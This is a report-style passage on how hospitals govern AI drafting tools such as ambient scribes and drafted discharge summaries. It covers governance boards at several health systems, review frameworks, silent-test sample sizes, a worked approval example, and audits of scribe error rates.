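In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey and found that 77% used some form of generative AI. Ambient documentation was the most common use, at 73%, and 34% used AI to generate discharge summaries. Use of generative AI integrated with the EHR nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% to 61%. The paper describes 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 question covered only EHR-integrated tools.

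The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks whether a hospital "currently uses" each type of AI, so a hospital piloting a scribe in one clinic gives the same answer as a hospital where every doctor has one. Respondents might also read the item "Generate discharge summaries for patients" as either the clinical document that goes to the next doctor or the plain-language instructions that the patient takes home.

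Richwine and colleagues studied adoption, not testing, so these national analyses have no testing figures specific to drafted notes. Experience with predictive models may not carry over easily, because a hospital can compare a sepsis warning with whether the patient developed sepsis, but someone has to check a drafted note by reading it against the visit or the chart.

### The reasons hospitals give

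The reason hospital leaders give most plainly for forming boards is the pace of new features. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, its chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, said in TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Inova used to manage them with Word documents and spreadsheets. Lee Schwamm, chief digital health officer at Yale New Haven Health, told Cheney (2025), in *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance*, that about 15% of the system's digital health applications were overtly using AI and that the share could reach 60% within a year. He also argued that AI tools need different oversight from other equipment because their output isn't consistent and predictable, as an electrocardiogram machine's is.

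A single tool can lead a small hospital to form an AI committee. When North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, considered an ambient scribe in early 2025, its physicians asked whether patients had to consent. The hospital already obtained consent for human scribes, but nobody was sure whether that consent covered software that stores recordings on a vendor's servers. Batchelder and Dale (2026), in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, recount that the hospital's ethics committee recommended telling patients and asking for consent, and proposed a separate group to set policy for AI in general. That group became the hospital's AI committee.

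The legal concern behind this episode was more about the recording than the signed note. Batchelder and Dale cite lawsuits over inadequate disclosure and consent. They also describe a founding principle that clinicians remain accountable for clinical judgement and the organisation for privacy and safety. A hospital that holds its doctors to that principle has reason to ask whether they can realistically check the drafts they sign. Executives in the CHIME survey had similar worries, with 63% naming output quality or hallucinations as the main data risk and 27% naming automation bias, the most common operational concern.

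Staff do not always wait for approval to use AI tools. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, told Becker's Hospital Review that doctors, nurses and managers use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini at home and want the same efficiency at work. Emory gave them access to such models in a secure environment that meets federal privacy rules. North Country's committee wrote policies on unapproved chatbots and worked with the IT department on technical barriers to stop staff entering patient information into public tools. A board that only rejects tools may not know what staff are using, because a doctor without an approved scribe can still paste her notes into a chatbot.

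Clinician burnout is one reason hospitals adopt drafting tools, and it puts pressure on the boards that review them. *AI and Governance* (Peairs, 2025), a slide deck by the co-chair of Johns Hopkins Medicine's AI Oversight Council, lists less burnout and less documentation among the system's example goals. One slide reads "We need to move fast. We need to move carefully." Everson and colleagues suggest that hospitals expect generative AI to relieve burnout and let them see more patients, and that they also copy one another. Boards will find it harder to wait for evidence when their doctors are asking for relief and nearby hospitals have already bought an AI scribe.

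The remaining reason for forming a board is that a vendor's results come from other hospitals' patients. In the survey that Advisory Board summarised, 80% of respondents found it difficult to verify vendors' claims without formal governance, and 70% had experienced at least one failed AI pilot. Robbie Freeman, chief digital transformation officer at Mount Sinai in New York, argues that a health system needs a strong evaluation team to know how tools perform on its own patients. Hospitals still use evidence from elsewhere, as Peairs did when she presented the case for AI scribes with figures from Kaiser, a different health system.

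### Five boards compared

The table sets out five arrangements as the hospitals' own leaders have described them.

| Health system | Who takes part | What they can decide | How a request moves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale New Haven | Chief digital health officer (chair), the chiefs of information, health information, research information, data analytics and quality, a vice president, and experts who build and install AI tools | Advisory: they send a proposal on to deployment, return it for refinement or decline it | Through the governance that already covers all digital health tools | Cheney |
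| Johns Hopkins | An oversight council of 21, drawn from clinical departments, informatics, nursing, finance, law, patient safety and bioethics, and three subcouncils | Whether to pilot a tool, whether to deploy it widely, and whether it still performs | An operations team passes it to the clinical, imaging or operations subcouncil, which advances it, rejects it or asks for more information | Peairs |
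| Emory | Groups within each specialty or department | Ordinary uses in their own area | Triggers send riskier uses up for further review | Becker's Hospital Review |
| Mount Sinai | A separate assurance lab and a central governance team | The lab tests a tool and makes a recommendation to the governance team | Higher-risk tools go to the lab before deployment | TechTarget |
| North Country | Clinicians, IT, clinical informatics, operations, compliance and ethics | Recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral | A request form, a vendor questionnaire, and a fast track for administrative tools | Batchelder and Dale |

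Yale New Haven's committee has many senior executives, who can find money and staff for a tool once they support it. It also includes people who build and install AI tools, who know how the software fails, though some may be judging their own work. Schwamm's safeguard is to set the measure of success before adoption, as researchers do in a clinical trial, so nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards.

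Mount Sinai separates testing from approval. The lab looks for poor performance, bias and unintended harm, and sends its recommendation to the governance team. The lab is only partly independent because it belongs to the health system that wants the tools, but its staff have at least one task that doesn't depend on a launch date.

Johns Hopkins has the broadest published membership. Its council includes the revenue cycle and controller's offices, which matter here because coders bill from the drafted notes. Software that connects to a clinical system, or that the whole organisation will use, is also supposed to go through the health system's general intake process for new technology. An AI scribe from an outside company would therefore normally go through more than one review.

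Only 25% of committees in the CHIME survey had an ethics or bioethics member, while chief information officers sat on 63%. Johns Hopkins and North Country both include ethicists. None of the published membership lists for Yale New Haven, Johns Hopkins and North Country includes a patient.

North Country's committee is part of the hospital's management and handles the day-to-day work. Significant matters reach the trustees through the usual executive and clinical reports. A committee that recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral has no listed option to reject a tool permanently, although deferring it indefinitely would have much the same effect.

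### What boards have decided

The clearest published setback for a drafting feature is in one line of Peairs's slides, which are on the website of the Maryland Health Care Commission, a state agency. Her list of Johns Hopkins's clinical AI projects includes Epic's inpatient chart summaries, starting with hospital-course notes, and beside them she wrote "Tried & failed. Re-trialing new Epic version."

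The slide does not identify what failed. The summaries may have contained too many errors, doctors may have ignored them, or the software may not have worked properly inside the record. Inaccuracy is a plausible cause, since the early version that NYU Langone tested often put events in the wrong order, but the slide does not confirm it. It also does not show whether the oversight council stopped the trial or the clinicians running the pilot gave up. The second trial shows that Johns Hopkins treated its verdict as applying only to one version of the feature.

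Her list, which appears to date from early 2025, also includes Abridge's ambient scribe, which had gone live across the system within three months, first in outpatient clinics, then in emergency departments and then on inpatient wards. Epic's drafted replies to patients were in pilots for support staff, with low uptake.

Other health systems have reached different decisions on similar features. In November 2025, Yale New Haven was still assessing an Epic toolkit that writes discharge summaries. Providence, which has 51 hospitals, had 12 AI uses in Epic, including Draft Hospital Course, after an upgrade in April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence launches 12 Epic AI tools*. Adar Palis, who oversees clinical applications there, wrote that "intentional deployment beats theoretical perfection every time". Providence may have had a better version than the one Johns Hopkins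 rejected, or a lower standard for adopting it. Outsiders cannot tell which without published test results from both.

Memorial Health's decision to hold off on 50 Epic AI features, which Diaz reported in September 2026, was about timing, not a judgement that the features are unsafe. Inspira Health instead started its new Epic record with 50 AI tools running, according to *Inspira launches Epic EHR with 50 AI suite tools* in Becker's Hospital Review. Inspira is spending $120 million on the system over ten years and expects to turn off around 100 third-party applications. A hospital that has justified a purchase by what the new system will replace has a financial reason to switch features on early, whatever its oversight board thinks of each one.

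Boards often set conditions on a tool rather than simply approving or refusing it. Johns Hopkins's subcouncils often ask for a pilot and then a second evaluation. North Country's committee decided what consent patients must give before an ambient scribe records them, and required a way to opt out or an alternative where needed. Conditions like these change how clinicians use a tool, but they attract less attention than a list of 50 postponed features.

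### A bottleneck or a formality

Safdar has warned about both too little oversight and too much central control. He argues that a single committee in a large system becomes "a choke point" for new tools.

If a single committee at a system like Inova met once a month, reviewed that month's 12 new features, and re-examined each of the 70 live ones once a year, as North Country's rules require for its tools, it would face about 18 items at every meeting. A two-hour meeting would allow less than seven minutes for each. The committee would have to either delay features for months to review them properly or keep to the schedule by approving most of them based on the paperwork.

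The paperwork used to review a tool can be weak. Under Inova's earlier process, for example, vendors supplied information about their own products, and the Inova leader sponsoring a tool completed its ethics assessment. McManus has since moved Inova to a shared platform that Inova is developing with the company Signal 1. Mount Sinai is testing the same platform to see whether it reduces the staff time each tool needs.

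Emory lets specialties and departments govern their own AI and passes a case upwards only when it meets one of several triggers. Safdar lists patient-facing autonomy, agentic behaviour (software that takes actions on its own), conflicts of interest and unauthorised use as triggers. He reasons that the people who do the work know what they need and can make sound decisions if they know which warning signs call for a closer look.

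This approach saves the central group's time for unusual cases, and a cardiology group will probably spot a badly summarised heart-failure admission sooner than a committee of executives would. But an ordinary drafted note might not set off any of these triggers, because the patient doesn't interact with it, the software takes no action, and the hospital has authorised it. A hospital-course summary that a doctor signs without having seen most of the admission would stay with the local group, even though nobody may be in a good position to check it. Adding a trigger for notes whose signer did not witness the events would catch it. Orders that a scribe infers from a conversation might already count as agentic behaviour, depending on how strictly Emory reads the term.

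Local control also suits an imaging tool, which belongs to radiology, better than a scribe that nearly every specialty can use. If each group sets its own conditions for the scribe, a patient might have to give explicit consent in one clinic and only see a poster in the next. A central board could set the common conditions and let specialty groups decide whether the drafts are good enough for their own notes.

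North Country sorts tools by purpose and fast-tracks administrative ones that play no part in diagnosis or other decisions about patient care. Scheduling software clearly qualifies, but a drafted note is much harder to classify because a vendor can describe note-writing as paperwork. North Country's committee, at least, treated ambient scribes as a risk to both privacy and the accuracy of the record.

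### Hospitals without specialist staff

Small hospitals have fewer staff and less money for this work. In the survey that Advisory Board summarised, the median small hospital planned to spend 2.3% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large systems. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate predictive models on their own patients.

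Small hospitals are not much slower to adopt generative AI, however. Richwine and colleagues compared critical access hospitals, a federal category for small and mostly remote hospitals, with others that were similar in size, vendor and finances. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI, but only 3 points less likely to use generative AI, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the smaller gap partly to ambient scribes, which hospitals regard as low-risk and which can work with less structured data. A small hospital may therefore have a scribe before anyone there has tested an AI tool.

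North Country, a critical access hospital nearly two hours from the nearest tertiary centre, oversees AI without a chief AI officer, innovation team or data science department. Its committee draws on existing staff, some with little or no previous experience of AI. Batchelder and Dale value these newcomers because they ask basic questions about what could go wrong in a real clinic. The person requesting a tool must name the problem it solves, the data it uses and an accountable owner. That owner later reports the results to the committee, which reviews the tool again every year and after major upgrades.

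Such a process costs little but relies heavily on vendor documents. North Country asks vendors about validation, bias testing and how they prevent drift, and a committee without data scientists may struggle to challenge the answers. The hospital's move to Epic in spring 2027 will test the process, since it expects many new AI features by then.

A small hospital that belongs to a larger system can use the system's board, but that board may not test the tool on the small hospital's patients. Independent hospitals depend more on their vendor, and Everson and colleagues conclude that this gives EHR companies a greater duty to ensure their tools are safe and effective. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build their own capacity.

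Resources are a constraint as well as size. HFMA found that more than 80% of the health systems it surveyed lacked enough resources to implement AI solutions, as did half of those with mature AI programmes.

### Who tells these stories

Almost everything known about these five boards comes from people who run them or work closely with them. Schwamm chairs the Yale New Haven committee, Peairs co-chairs the Johns Hopkins council, and Safdar oversees AI governance at Emory. Andrea Dale co-chairs the North Country committee. She wrote about it in an article labeled as sponsored, with Jed Batchelder, whose consultancy advises hospitals on governance. Inova is helping develop the platform that McManus praised.

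Hospital leaders know their boards better than any outsider, and nothing suggests that they are misleading anyone. But they choose which examples to give, and they are unlikely to give a conference talk about a board that approves everything without reading it. They also tend to link good results to the tools they approved. Schwamm mentioned that deaths at Yale New Haven's hospitals fell significantly in the year after it adopted software that identifies deteriorating patients, but added that it was difficult to know whether the software was responsible.

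The national surveys share part of this weakness, because the chief information officer usually answers them for the hospital and often sits on the committee being described. The slide from Johns Hopkins is more persuasive than most of this material because Peairs had no obvious reason to publicize a failure.

None of the five accounts reports how many requests a board received, how many it refused, how long it took, or how many tools it switched off after approving them. Outsiders would need these figures to check the boards.

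## What a board checks before a drafting feature is switched on

Hospitals publish little about what their boards decide, but several organisations have published the questions their reviewers use. Together, these questions show what documentation a board can request before a drafting feature is used in live patient records. Some were written when hospital AI mostly produced risk scores, so reviewers have to adapt them to software that drafts notes.

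### Where the questions come from

The most detailed set of checks comes from Advocate Health, a large health system in the southeastern and midwestern United States. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*. To build it, they read earlier frameworks, interviewed 23 people across the system, including five patients, and held a half-day workshop with 33 specialists in fields such as law, ethics and clinical care. FAIR-AI covers almost any AI a hospital might use, including back-office software and generative tools. Its developers acknowledge that the usual ways of validating a model often cannot work for generative tools, so reviewers may have to rely on user feedback and expert opinion. They report no test of the framework on drafted notes.

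Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* (2022) describes how Duke Health reviews, approves and manages predictive models through a process called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. The process covered 52 models when Duke's team first published it, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review of such frameworks. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence including a training plan, screenshots of the interface and a fact sheet for users. Reviewers also want a record of changes to the tool's "recommended threshold(s)", which apply to risk scores but not to drafted notes.

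Stanford Health Care requires a FURM ("fair, useful and reliable AI models") assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment's three stages. Reviewers first ask whether the tool is worth having, using a simulation of its benefits, a financial projection and interviews about ethics. They then work out how to install it, and finally plan how to measure its effects. Of the tools the team assessed, the closest to note drafting was a GPT-4 feature that drafts replies to patients' messages. The reviewers did only the ethics part for that feature, judging a usefulness estimate and financial projections unnecessary, so that the project could move to a pilot.

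The American Medical Association's *Governance for AI* (2025) is a shorter version of a toolkit for health care organisations. It covers AI in general and reports no test of its advice, but it raises the question of how an organisation will monitor documentation tools for hallucinations.

### What the tool may do, and with which data

The review file starts with the tool's intended use. At Advocate Health, the leader who wants the tool fills in an intake form covering the problem it should solve, the intended use, the expected benefits, the risks (including a worst case), the evidence on the tool's development and performance, and any FDA approval. For a drafting feature, the intended use should name the type of note, the patients and the person who will sign. Reviewers can test a tool against "drafts the hospital course for adult medical inpatients" but not against "reduces documentation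 burden."

The board should list excluded uses separately, because staff can easily extend a feature to new uses when it is one click away in the chart. Wells and colleagues single out care at the beginning and end of life, consent to treatment, and judgements about a patient's capacity to decide. A scribe that does well in a knee clinic may do badly in a family meeting about withdrawing life support, where exact words matter and several relatives may talk at once.

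For a chart-based tool, the file should list which entries the software reads, how far back it goes and what it skips. For a scribe, it should state how long the hospital and the vendor keep the audio and transcript, and who can open them. The board needs to settle retention and access before anyone prints a patient leaflet, since the leaflet may commit the hospital to deleting the records. Royal Devon, an NHS provider in England, tells patients that their information is deleted automatically once the documentation is complete, as Atiku reports.

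Privacy law requires a contract with the vendor, but the Canadian privacy regulators in Atiku's collection also tell hospitals to examine its terms closely. Ontario's commissioner wants hospitals to get details of the vendor's intended uses, training data and testing, and to be cautious if the vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since health care usually is one. Saskatchewan's commissioner warns about clauses that let a vendor reuse patient data, and about "function creep", where the product gains new capabilities after the hospital signs. A US board could also require notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, because a change can make the hospital's own tests obsolete.

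Manitoba steers clinics towards a national list of nine pre-qualified scribe vendors, which saves each clinic much of the checking. Ontario says every organisation must still do its own checks. That seems right for accuracy, because pre-qualification for privacy and security doesn't show whether a tool writes good cardiology notes.

### Errors, and whose notes contain them

Under FAIR-AI, a hospital may skip local validation if there is strong evidence from elsewhere, or if its data and setting closely resemble those in which the developer tested the tool. Neither condition is easy to meet when each hospital writes its own prompt. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's sepsis model, a predictive AI tool, as a warning. Many hospitals had installed it before researchers checked it on patients outside its development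 data and found that it performed poorly.

Reviewers also need to agree on which errors to count. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* lists several that apply to drafted notes, including missing negatives (the patient has no fever, and the note omits it), unsupported details, confused timing and excessive length. The board then has to set a pass mark. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticises Stanford's process because the decision to go ahead does not depend on any specific test of the model's performance. Without a pass mark, a board that sees three errors in 100 notes will have to debate whether that is too many, possibly with the tool's sponsor present.

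A drafting tool can perform acceptably overall but poorly for some patients. Ontario's commissioner notes that AI scribes have limitations in multilingual conversations and with people who speak limited English. FAIR-AI places a tool in its highest risk tier if the tool lacks adequate evidence for key subgroups.

A board that tests a scribe only in family medicine will learn little about how it performs in psychiatry. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) report on Hyperscribe, a scribe from the record vendor Canvas Medical, where some of them work. One clinician complained that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the draft recorded them as hers. The clinicians who evaluated drafts for the company found that behavioural health and oncology visits took longer to judge than others.

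### Checking time, training, patients and bills

Stanford's reviewers draw a diagram of each point at which someone acts on a tool's output. For a drafted note, the diagram should show who reads the draft, when, and what they compare it with. The board can then estimate how long checking will take. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and needs two minutes to check each draft needs 40 minutes a day. If her schedule has no room for that, she will check quickly, whatever the policy requires. Cary and colleagues want nurses to help map these workflows and pilot the tools, because nurses know which steps a committee would overlook.

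The file should also cover training, but Atiku found that official guidance rarely defines what a trained user can do, or when users need retraining after the product changes. A demonstration is a poor substitute for training. At the hospital in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, staff presented the tool in a test environment during a one-hour session before launch. Such a session can expose a confusing screen but would rarely catch an error that appears in one note in a hundred. A better exercise would give clinicians drafts with known errors and then show them which errors they had missed.

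Guidance on telling patients about AI drafting varies widely. Australia's safety commission accepts posters in the waiting room, while Saskatchewan's checklist calls for express written consent. Health PEI, the health authority of Prince Edward Island, gives staff a script that includes the words "you can say no". Whichever approach a board chooses, its file should name the person who will write the note when a patient refuses, because a doctor who has to write it herself at the end of her clinic has a reason not to offer the choice very clearly. Saskatchewan's commissioner asks clinics whether they have staff to write these notes.

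For billing, FAIR-AI puts a tool in the top tier if its codes reach the permanent record or an outside party without human review. Even with human review, a tool can raise bills by prompting staff to record more. Stanford's ethics reviewers raised that concern about a tool for improving inpatient documentation and coding, noting that it could increase what patients pay themselves. The board should therefore record the hospital's usual mix of codes before launch so that it can spot a shift. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes how one health system introduced an ambient scribe through a randomised trial and automated part of this work by using language models to review diagnosis codes.

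### Who owns the tool, and who can stop it

Stanford names three owners: a representative of the clinical service, someone responsible for the budget, and someone responsible for the software. Advocate Health relies on the leader who requested the tool, who must regularly confirm that staff still use it as approved, that its data and workflows have not changed much, that it delivers the expected benefit, and that no new risks or regulatory concerns have appeared. The requester knows the tool best but also has the most to lose by reporting that it has failed, so a board might ask someone else to countersign.

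A stop rule defines when the hospital will switch the feature off. Callahan and colleagues suggest that the monitoring plan might include minimum performance thresholds that trigger an update. The National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for AI calls for monitoring but, as Cary and colleagues note, doesn't specify how often to monitor or what threshold to use. So each board has to write its own rule, with a measure, a threshold and a person who can act on it without waiting for the next meeting.

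### Silent tests and the rule of three

In a silent test ("shadow deployment" in FDA's discussion paper), the tool runs on real cases, but nobody uses its output for care. Duke includes one as a phase of its process, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review. At Stanford, the test has to show whether the model handles its inputs as intended, whether inputs and outputs match what the team saw in past data, and whether either changes over time. A computer can check most of this for a risk score, but someone has to read each drafted note against its source.

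A silent test is fairly easy to arrange for a hospital-course summary. The software drafts a summary for each discharge, the doctor writes her own without seeing the draft, and reviewers later compare both with the chart. The hospital also learns how often its doctors make the same mistakes as the software, which is the fairest standard for judging it. Testing a scribe silently is harder, because patients must agree to be recorded and the clinician still has to write the note.

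When the reviewers find no serious errors, the strength of that evidence depends on how many notes they read. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with seeing none, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, that highest rate is very close to 3/*n*.

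| Notes read, with no serious error found | Rates the test rules out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | above about 10% |
| 60 | above about 5% |
| 300 | above about 1% |
| 3,000 | above about 0.1% |

If a board finds no serious errors in 60 notes, such errors could still occur in one note out of 20. The rule also applies to each subgroup separately. If 30 of the 300 notes concern patients who needed an interpreter, finding no serious errors in those 30 rules out only rates above about 10%.

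The rule assumes that the notes are a random sample and that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 70%, then finding no serious errors in 300 notes rules out rates above about 1.4%, not 1%. The rule also assumes that the tool stays the same, so a new prompt or model restarts the count.

Reading notes takes a lot of time. Shah and colleagues' evaluators reported a median of 18 minutes per case, including time to write the scoring criteria. At that pace, 300 notes would take 90 hours. Records of a two-week hospital stay also take longer to read than those of a clinic visit.

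A silent test also cannot show what clinicians would do with the drafts, because they never see them. Stanford follows it with a "loud" deployment, where staff act on the output and the team measures the results. A vendor's claim to have run a silent test doesn't guarantee much. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, reports that health care has no formal guidance for silent tests and that the studies vary in their terms and methods.

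### Risk tiers and the signature

Boards use risk tiers to decide how much scrutiny each request gets. At Advocate Health, a data scientist and the requester answer ten screening questions. If no answer raises a concern, the tool is rated low risk. Other tools get a longer review. A tool is moderate risk if its possible harms are more than minor but the surrounding workflow controls them adequately. It is high risk if it could do significant harm, has unresolved legal or ethical problems, or lacks enough evidence. A single high-risk answer sends the tool to the governance committee, which can approve it under strict conditions, limit it to a pilot or study, or refuse it. Wells and colleagues chose not to add up points because a total can hide a single serious risk.

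A clinician's signature lets the requester give more favorable answers to several of the board's questions. The requester can truthfully say that a person reviews the text before it enters the record or affects a bill, and that the workflow mitigates harm. Wells and colleagues' examples of moderate risk include tools that influence documentation and produce output that people review. Other institutions may not class a documentation tool as clinical. Stanford, for example, classed its documentation and coding tool as operational.

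Yet a reviewer who answers FAIR-AI's questions literally may put a drafting tool in the top risk tier. Recording people counts as high risk, which would include every ambient scribe. So does using a "blackbox" model that could cause more than minor harm, which would include most drafting tools because the term covers deep learning too complex to understand. Two careful reviewers could therefore put the same scribe in different tiers, and Wells and colleagues accept that hospitals may need to reword the questions to get consistent answers.

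There is a good case for giving drafting features lower priority for review. A clinician has a chance to catch an error in a draft before it can hurt anyone, and often that clinician was in the room with the patient. Notes that doctors type themselves contain errors too. Review capacity is also scarce. Stanford's team had the staff to complete one assessment a month, and a system like Inova gets far more new features than that. Time spent reviewing a scribe is taken from reviewing software that acts without a human check.

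The argument against a lower-risk tier is that it relies on clinicians to catch errors before they sign the notes, but doesn't require the hospital to test whether they do. Nobody may have tested this safeguard at that hospital. An AI scribe may also draft thousands of notes a week, so even a small error rate can leave errors in many of them.

Much of the disagreement is about how often clinicians catch errors, which a committee cannot settle by discussion. In the meantime, a clinician's signature should lower a tool's risk tier only if the signer has a realistic chance of noticing the mistake. A tool that drafts hospital-course summaries therefore belongs in a higher tier than a scribe when the signer saw little of the stay, even though the summary tool doesn't record anyone. Low-tier tools still need scrutiny, and the American Medical Association advises organisations to monitor every AI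 tool regardless of its risk level.

### A worked example

The following hospital and its numbers are invented. The head of hospital medicine asks the board to switch on a feature that drafts the hospital course for discharge summaries. Her service discharges 9,000 patients a year, and family doctors complain that the summaries arrive late. On the intake form, she describes the worst case, in which the draft lists a blood thinner that the team stopped after a bleed, the family doctor renews it, and the patient bleeds again.

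The board first narrows the request by excluding hospice patients, newborns, and anyone who arrived from another hospital with scanned records that the software cannot read. An analyst then explains which entries the feature uses, and the board learns that the hospital's settings skip very short notes. The board records this as a risk but leaves the setting unchanged for now.

The requester proposes the moderate tier because a doctor signs every summary. The board checks the rota and finds that on about a third of discharges, the signing doctor first met the patient that day, so it puts the feature in the high tier and asks for a silent test. Before anyone reads a draft, the board defines a serious error as a hallucination or omission that could lead the next clinician to harm the patient. To pass, the test must rule out a rate of serious errors above 2%.

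The first 60 drafts have no errors, and the requester asks to go live. The board refuses because the true error rate could still be nearly 5%, or about 450 discharges a year. After 300 drafts, reviewers have found four serious errors. In three of them, the draft doesn't mention that a medicine was stopped, and each time the software had skipped the one-line entry recording the decision. The observed error rate is 1.3%, but the true rate could be as high as about 3%, so the feature fails. A tool with a 1.3% error rate would pass a 60-note test with no errors about 45% of the time.

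The analyst changes the setting so that the software reads short entries. Because this makes it a different tool, the reviewers start again with 300 new discharges. This time they find one serious error, which puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 1.6%, and the feature passes. At half an hour per chart, the two rounds took 300 hours of clinicians' time. A smaller hospital could not easily spare that much time and might have to share the testing with neighbouring hospitals.

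The board approves a three-month pilot on two wards. Doctors who met the patient that day must check every medication change against the medication record before signing, and the service gives them ten minutes per discharge to do it. The head of hospital medicine owns the tool, and the hospital's patient safety officer can switch it off. Each month, reviewers will read 50 signed summaries, and the feature stops if two or more contain a serious error. If 1% of all signed summaries had a serious error, this rule would stop the feature by chance in about one month in 11. If 5% did, it would stop the feature in about seven months out of ten. The board accepts some false alarms to catch a bad tool early.

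### Whether a framework leads to better decisions

There is little evidence on these checks, and most of it describes what boards do rather than the results. Wells and colleagues report that reviewers have sorted about half of the AI tools at Advocate Health into the low tier since the framework began. This suggests that the screening saves time, but not that the reviewers sorted the tools correctly. They also found that many proposed tools lacked the evidence to support implementation and needed a pilot or further research first. This finding is more useful, although a hospital without a framework might have noticed the same gaps.

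At Stanford, two of the first six assessments led to implementation. Callahan and colleagues write that others were held back mostly because the tool would help too few patients or cost too much. Those are sensible reasons, but they concern value more than safety, and the paper includes no results from the two implemented tools.

Shah and colleagues criticise FAIR-AI and similar work for lacking operational data, and provide some of their own. Canvas tested seven versions of Hyperscribe against criteria that clinicians had written, and the median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all of the gain came when Canvas moved to newer language models, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the models probably contributed more than changes to prompts or data formats. The testing usefully showed which version was better, but it was a vendor's study of its own product, had no comparison group, and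 assessed drafts rather than patient safety.

The randomised trial in the *Novel Playbook* tested a scribe, so it cannot isolate the effect of the governance around it, though the team credits that governance as a key to its success. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found a similar gap in the wider literature. There are many calls for tools to have owners and retirement plans, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them.

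Comparing patient harm between hospitals with and without a framework would take a very large study, because serious harm from a note is rare and hard to trace. Smaller tests would still help. A health system could give two groups of reviewers the same request file and see whether they choose the same tier, or put a known flaw in a file and see who notices it.

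## How often drafted notes are wrong, from audits

A hospital that cannot spare 300 hours for a silent test may want to use a published error rate instead. Figures from several research teams and vendors range from hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences to errors of some kind in 70% of notes. The products differ, as do what each team counted and how strictly it counted.

All of these studies are audits, in which reviewers compare a drafted note with its source and list what is wrong or missing. The source is the recording or transcript of the visit for an ambient scribe, and the patient's record for a chart-based summary.

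### 565 notes from three scribes

One of the most detailed audits is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), which ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes. The team calls them A, B and C and has said it will not identify them. No real patients were involved. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians saw actors, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40, including 30 with planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript and wrote each note in two formats, so it supplied 282 of the 565 notes.

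Language models did most of the reviewing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. For each of those, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject the possible error if rejecting it was at all defensible. A third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 possible errors, about one in ten of those checked.

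At least one verified error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products because Scribe A did not have to process audio. The median note had no errors, while one had 18. Several searches could find the same mistake, so the team's main estimate is that the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. This double counting does not affect the share of notes with errors.

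The reviewing model graded 476 of the surviving errors, about three-quarters, as critical, meaning they could plausibly change what a clinician does or affect safety. That share does not apply to all scribe errors, because the earlier stages had already removed most trivial candidates.

### What the scribes got wrong

The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Another note replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

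Another 93 findings were invented names or sexes. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and one whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe built into the EHR would already have the patient's name and sex, so these errors are probably less common in hospitals. The same may be true of the 44 findings in which a phrase such as "yesterday" became a calendar date. Without these two groups, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The scribes also filled gaps in the audio with specific details instead of marking them as unknown, and scribes in hospitals probably do this too.

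Scribes B and C also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. On one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet Scribe C's note had a physical examination section describing the rash. A later reader would assume the clinician had seen the rash. There were 42 such findings, which came from ten consultations and represented about 13 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues give no rate for this failure because they did not know how many of the other consultations were by phone.

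In 53 findings, all from Scribe A, the note left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient. In another 46, the note recorded a plan as something already done. One note listed an ECG as performed when the patient still had to book it, and another showed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. The oddest group of findings came from a single consultation. The clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but notes from two scribes recorded the splint as fitted.

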